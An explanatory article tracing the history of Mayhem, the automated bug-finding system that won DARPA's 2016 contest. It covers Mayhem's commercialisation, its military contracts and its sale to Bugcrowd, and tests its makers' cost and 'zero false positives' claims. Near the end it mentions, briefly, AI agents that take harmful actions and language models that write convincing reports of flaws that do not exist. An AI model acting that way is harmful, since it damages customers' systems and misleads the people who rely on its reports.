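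Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that teams solved two challenges at that final with major help from language models, which were not much use on the rest. By April 2026 the company found that AI agents could solve nearly every challenge at BSidesSF, an easier contest. Sixteen teams there completed every challenge, but only one had come close the year before. AI working alone still could not solve most challenges at the level of DEF CON.

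The organisers of the DEF CON qualifier in May 2026 allowed AI help as long as people led the work and teams declared how they used it. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes two challenges faced by a Brazilian team that came 28th of 686. In the first, the team had to decode a radio recording. Its agents tried many encodings without success, partly because the team had wrongly assumed that the signal contained student identities.

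The second challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with network data, from which a login code was missing. People typed in the data by hand, and one of them realised that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole message, could narrow down the missing characters. This required the exact time of the message, which an agent deduced from other data.

In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, written for the security company OtterSec, Debono (2026) said that AI could now solve most stand-alone contest puzzles at the first attempt. He considered attack-and-defence games like the DEF CON final a better test but only a partial solution, because success in them often depends on preparation and on copying exploits automatically, and AI speeds up both.

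Blue Water won the August 2026 final with 578,103 points, and the second team scored 454,797. The joint team that had won the previous four finals did not compete because its members, including PPP, were now designing the challenges. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, described tasks such as protecting a web browser from 1994 and working with an invented computer architecture. In its account, Georgia Tech credited the team's players and didn't mention AI tools.

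AI had a clearer role in a smaller contest at the same convention, which tested car hacking. The company AUTOCRYPT says it beat 83 teams and finished all the challenges in half of the 50 hours allowed, with people working alongside several AI agents to look for flaws (ThreatCluster, *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition*, 2026). AI Village's *HalCTF* announced a separate contest at the convention in which each agent had to find the flags without human help once a run began.

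## What became of Mayhem, and have Brumley's claims held up?

Brumley and his co-founders set up ForAllSecure in 2012. According to Brumley's company history, their university research led to four US patents, which Carnegie Mellon owned and licensed exclusively to ForAllSecure. After the final, he used the $2 million prize to start turning Mayhem into a product.

The product omitted much of the contest system. Simonite reported in *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*, an article for Wired, that Brumley put aside Mayhem's offensive capabilities because he thought defence was more important. The product still attacked programs, but to show their owners what was wrong with them.

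ForAllSecure also left out automatic patching, which had earned Mayhem thousands of points in the final. Brumley wrote that potential customers most wanted a tool that found defects, built test suites and checked the quality of patches, and that the rest of the contest system would follow "over time", but it apparently never did. The product list when the company was sold in 2025 has no tool that writes patches for flawed binaries, though it includes one that removes unused code and risky third-party components and another advertised as able to "fix" flaws in the interfaces between programs.

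### From contest programs to Linux

DARPA had delivered every contest program in a form that Mayhem could run immediately. Customers' software was much more varied, so ForAllSecure started with Linux, and in 2020 Mayhem still supported only Linux. Installation was also a new problem. A contest system "really only has to work for the developers", Brumley told Eversden (2020) in *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity*, while a product has to install repeatedly at sites its makers don't know.

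Ned Williamson tried Mayhem on objdump, a standard Linux tool that displays the contents of a compiled program. Other people had already fuzzed its code heavily, and new bug reports had become rare. Williamson reported on ForAllSecure's blog that in about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found 12 bugs that were then listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Three of them corrupted memory, which might have let an attacker run code, and eight could leak memory. Williamson credited the combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution, which is plausible, but he didn't run an ordinary fuzzer for the same 60 hours to compare.

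Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies' websites, tested Mayhem in late 2019 on its image-resizing software. David Haynes, a Cloudflare engineer, supplied a few sample photos, and Mayhem altered them until one crashed the program. Cloudflare then made Mayhem a standard part of its security tools. Haynes told Simonite that most fuzzers needed too much adaptation for each new program and Mayhem needed less.

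### The Pentagon contract and the sale

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, began working with ForAllSecure in 2017. In one trial, Mayhem took minutes to find a flaw in the control software of a passenger plane that also has a military version. The manufacturer confirmed and fixed the flaw.

Finding military buyers took longer. *Pentagon's Silicon Valley outfit seeks to shift from 'experimental' to 'transformative'* (Doubleday, 2020) reports that in March 2020 the unit was still looking for programme offices to pay for the technology. Ben Quimby, an Army officer who managed the unit's cyber products, said these offices "already have a huge backlog of issues they know about" and might not welcome a tool that found more.

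The production agreement of 23 April 2020 allowed the military to spend up to $45 million, though Eversden and others reported it as a $45 million contract. The Defense Innovation Unit's *2020 Annual Report* (2020) lists the agreement with "a $45M ceiling", and ForAllSecure (2020) announced it as worth "up to $45 million". Neither document gives the amount the military paid. The earlier prototype contract was worth $6.3 million. Mayhem's users included two Air Force cyber units, the Navy's ship and submarine command, and an Army research centre.

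ForAllSecure also raised $15 million from the investment firm New Enterprise Associates. It raised another $21 million in 2022, for a total of at least $36 million, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security. In September 2025 it won a two-year contract with the Missile Defense Agency worth up to $1,974,601, which HigherGov's *Definitive Contract HQ086025CE022* (2025) lists under the company's old name.

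On 4 November 2025, five weeks after that contract began, Bugcrowd announced that it had bought the company, but did not disclose the terms. Bugcrowd runs programmes in which independent hackers look for flaws in its customers' software, often for a reward. CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* reported that all 11 employees moved to Bugcrowd. That was only two more than ForAllSecure had when it won the final.

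Bugcrowd told Kovacs, in *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*, that the purchase had nearly doubled Bugcrowd's valuation, which press reports had put at over $1 billion in 2024. That claim doesn't show how much Bugcrowd paid, and a buyer has an incentive to promote its purchase.

### Brumley at Bugcrowd

Brumley became Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, and his co-founder Avgerinos is now its vice-president of AI engineering. In April and May 2026, Brumley wrote for Bugcrowd about Copy Fail, a newly disclosed vulnerability, and published a benchmarking report on how far AI models can get in exploiting flaws. Another of his posts is titled "Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation". In *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, an interview with Pandagle, he warned that AI agents hallucinate and will take wrong or harmful actions, and said companies should test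 them before adding them to their security work.

Bugcrowd said at the time of the sale that it would build Mayhem into its platform, but it is unclear how far it has done so. In July 2026 it launched Savant Pathseeker, a set of AI agents that continuously test a customer's websites and the interfaces that other software uses to reach them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026), the product runs on leading AI companies' models, with "skills" written by Bugcrowd's specialists. The article doesn't mention Mayhem. Brumley's team may well have worked on Pathseeker, but there is no public sign that it includes Mayhem's symbolic executor.

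### Can a machine check the world's software?

Brumley argues for automation because new software appears far too fast for human experts to check. In 2018 he wrote that Apple's and Google's stores gained a new app every 13 seconds. His main evidence that a machine could keep up was a study of Debian, a free version of Linux that comes with tens of thousands of programs.

According to Brumley, Mayhem examined 37,391 Debian programs and found 13,875 new bugs. It also produced 250 exploits that open a shell, a command line from which an attacker can run other programs. He put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

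These figures are inconsistent. Brumley wrote that the study took three years of processor time, or five minutes per program, but three years is about 42 minutes per program. At five minutes each, the whole study would have taken just over four months. The costs don't match either. At 28 cents each, the bugs would have cost $3,885 in total, but 250 exploits at $21 each come to $5,250.

Both unit costs do fit an earlier run that Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues described in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (2014). They had extended Mayhem with veritesting, which combines many paths through a stretch of simple code into one formula.

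| | Run in the 2014 paper | Run in the 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 33,248 | 37,391 |
| Processor time | 18 months | 3 years |
| Distinct bugs | 11,687 | 13,875 |
| Exploits that open a shell | 152 | 250 |
| Stated cost per bug | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Total cost, from the cost per bug | $3,272 | $3,885 |
| That total divided by the exploits | $21.53 | $15.54 |

Brumley's $21 per exploit matches the earlier run and not the later one, so he very probably carried both unit costs over from it.

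Avgerinos and colleagues estimated the 28 cents by working out what Amazon would have charged for the work they ran on their own cluster of 100 virtual machines. Their total implies a price of about 25 cents an hour. At that price, the larger run's three years of processor time would cost about $6,500, or 47 cents per bug and $26 per exploit.

The processor time is also uncertain. The 2014 paper's text gives 18 months, but its table of results lists a total run time of 235,623,757 seconds, about seven and a half years. If the longer time is right, the earlier run would have cost about $1.40 per bug. That is still very cheap, so Brumley's point about cost holds even if his arithmetic is wrong.

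The results for that money are less impressive. The team counted crashes as one bug if the same chain of function calls led to them, which separates bugs only approximately. Partly for this reason, Reid, in *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, called the cost per bug an imperfect measure. Only 1.3 percent of the bugs in the 2014 paper led to a confirmed exploit.

Most of the bugs were not security problems. When the team reported its first 1,200 crashes to Debian in 2013, people on a security mailing list asked how many needed an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mayhem's co-developer replied that most of them "have no security implications" (Rebert (2013), in *Re*). Because Mayhem had not tested input from network connections, a crash mattered for security only if the program ran with higher privileges than its user or might open a file from somebody untrustworthy.

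ForAllSecure's later company history blurred the distinction between crashes and vulnerabilities. It described the crashes as "successful hacking of programs" and gave 28 cents as the price of a "vulnerability", while the 2014 paper gave that figure as the price of a unique crash.

The same problem affects Brumley's comparison of the $21 exploits with those of a hacker known as Loki, who had earned $145,000 at a 2016 contest for three exploits against the latest web browsers, or about $48,000 each. These are different kinds of exploit. Browser makers spend heavily on security, and a malicious website can attack anyone who visits it, whereas many Debian programs are small tools that users run on their own computers. If such a tool has no special privileges, a user who exploits it gets a shell that they could have opened anyway.

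Fixing bugs did not scale as well as finding them. By the time of the 2014 paper, the team had reported 1,043 crashes and Debian's maintainers had fixed 162 bugs. Avgerinos and colleagues wrote that they spent most of their time finding the right developer for each report and disclosing possible vulnerabilities responsibly.

### No false positives

Many security tools read a program's code and list everything that looks suspicious. Someone then has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. Mayhem reports a bug only when it has an input that triggers it. Security Weekly's *Bringing Autonomy to AppSec*, the description of a podcast interview with Brumley, sums up this approach as proving bugs "rather than trying to list all of them", with "zero false positives".

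The evidence supports him in a narrow sense. Each Debian report included a file or command that made the program crash, and the maintainers marked none of the 1,043 reports as impossible to reproduce. But a real crash is not always a security flaw, as Rebert's message shows. A customer who wanted only vulnerabilities would still have had to sort through the reports.

The claim also covers only half of what a buyer needs to know. Two measures describe how well a tool finds bugs:

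precision = real bugs reported ÷ all bugs reported

recall = real bugs reported ÷ all real bugs in the program

Having no false positives means that precision is 100 percent. A tool could achieve that by reporting one real bug and missing a thousand.

Mayhem's recall on real software is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the software contains, but results in the 2014 paper give an upper limit for one test. On 1,023 Linux programs, Mayhem found 148 bugs with veritesting and 76 without it. The version with veritesting missed 13 of those 76, so the programs had at least 161 bugs and its recall was at most 92 percent. The true figure was probably much lower because Mayhem's tests ran only about 40 percent of the code, although some of the rest belonged to shared libraries and may have been impossible to reach.

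Mayhem also relied on crashes to detect bugs. A banking program that lets one customer read another's statements may run without crashing, so a tester can only recognise the flaw by knowing what the program is meant to do.

When Bugcrowd (2025) announced the sale, it went further than Brumley, claiming that Mayhem's tool for testing interfaces could "find, validate, and fix" vulnerabilities "with 100% accuracy". This may just repeat the earlier claim that every vulnerability reported is real. If it means that the tool finds every vulnerability, Bugcrowd offered no evidence for it.

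### Should everyone be able to check software?

Brumley argued that insecure software mostly harms its users, but that they have to trust the developer to test it. In his company history he compared this with buying a car. Car buyers can consider safety because crash-test results are available, and he thought similar results for programs would push developers to write safer ones.

Mayhem removed one technical obstacle because it needed no source code. The military used it to test weapons software with or without the developers' help, and in the airliner test, an outsider found a flaw that the manufacturer then accepted. Two ForAllSecure interns also used Mayhem to find a flaw in software that sends video from a phone to a television, which earned them a reward from Netflix.

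All of these users were specialists, however. After the 2016 final, Brumley said that the prize money would help bring the technology to consumers "in the near future", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software*. ForAllSecure offered a free 30-day trial, but its customers were mainly the armed forces and large companies, and it listed no consumer product when Bugcrowd bought it. Mayhem was also restricted to Linux, which ruled out most of the programs on an ordinary person's computer or iPhone.

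Ordinary users also probably couldn't have done much with the results. Rebert thought the maintainers of the Debian programs were the best people to judge which crashes were dangerous, because that could require deep knowledge of the program. Even Quimby's customers, who had the power to demand repairs, had more known problems than they could deal with. Brumley's crash-test idea would need somebody to turn raw crashes into a rating that buyers could understand, and Mayhem didn't do that.

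### Fully autonomous security

In *The Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, the summary of a conference talk, Brumley (2018) wrote that "we need to move to a fully autonomous world for software security." He argued that people attack and defend at human speed, and that only machines could defend fast enough against other machines. In 2020 he told Simonite that the Cyber Grand Challenge had shown that full autonomy was possible.

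His article based on the same talk is more cautious. In it he credited people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scalability. He wrote that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw it has been programmed to find, while people invent new kinds of attack, such as the timing attack, which uses a program's response time to work out a secret. Once somebody has invented such an attack, a machine can check every program in the world for vulnerability to it.

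These two positions are compatible if people discover new types of attack and machines do the rest, though "fully autonomous" is a poor description of that arrangement.

Ruoyu Wang, a member of the Mechaphish team, doubted in 2020 that machines were ready to do even their share of the work. He told Simonite that many of the hard problems were "nowhere close to being solved" and that automated tools could not determine what a program was meant to do. He wanted tools that could detect when they were stuck and request human help.

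DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a much better test of the forecast than the 2016 contest. The finalists' systems again worked without human help, but they now had language models and looked for flaws in real open-source software. DARPA reported that together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

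That cost can't be compared directly with Mayhem's 28 cents. A task in 2025 involved analysing a substantial piece of software, while the 28 cents was an average over crashes in thousands of mostly small programs. The 2025 systems also had the source code, which Mayhem did not. Still, machines had now found and repaired flaws in software that people use, and Wang's doubts had become much less convincing within five years.

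AI has improved further since then, as the hacking contests of 2026 showed, but Bugcrowd still sells testing that combines people and machines. It described the purchase of Mayhem as a step towards "humans-in-the-loop" testing, and Pathseeker has a manual kill switch and lets customers pass difficult cases to human researchers. Braden Russell, Bugcrowd's chief technology officer, said at the launch that human researchers find previously unknown flaws that AI "simply can't find". This was wrong as a general statement, because the systems in DARPA's contest had found 18 previously unknown flaws a year earlier. Bugcrowd also has a commercial reason to make the claim, since its business depends on its human hackers.

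Brumley's own warning about agents that take harmful actions is a better argument for keeping people involved, because a machine could be excellent at finding flaws and still be unsafe to trust on a customer's live systems.

### The forecast and the methods

The results of 2025 support Brumley's forecast that machines would find and fix flaws in real software by themselves, but they give much less support to the methods that won in 2016. Mayhem relied on search and hand-written rules. Language models can read source code and work out what it is supposed to do, the ability that Wang found missing from the earlier tools.

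Some of Mayhem's methods are still in use. Finalists in 2025 used fuzzing alongside their language models, and they proved that a flaw existed by supplying an input that triggered it. Pathseeker likewise gives customers a reproducible proof that each flaw is exploitable. Such proof matters more with language models than it did with Mayhem, because a language model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

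Before the sale, Mayhem Security had also begun selling practice environments to companies that build language models. In these environments, an AI agent learns by trying to run real software, break it, and pass its tests. This training needs an automatic way to tell whether each attempt worked, and Mayhem had checked its own attacks since 2012 by running the program to see what happened.
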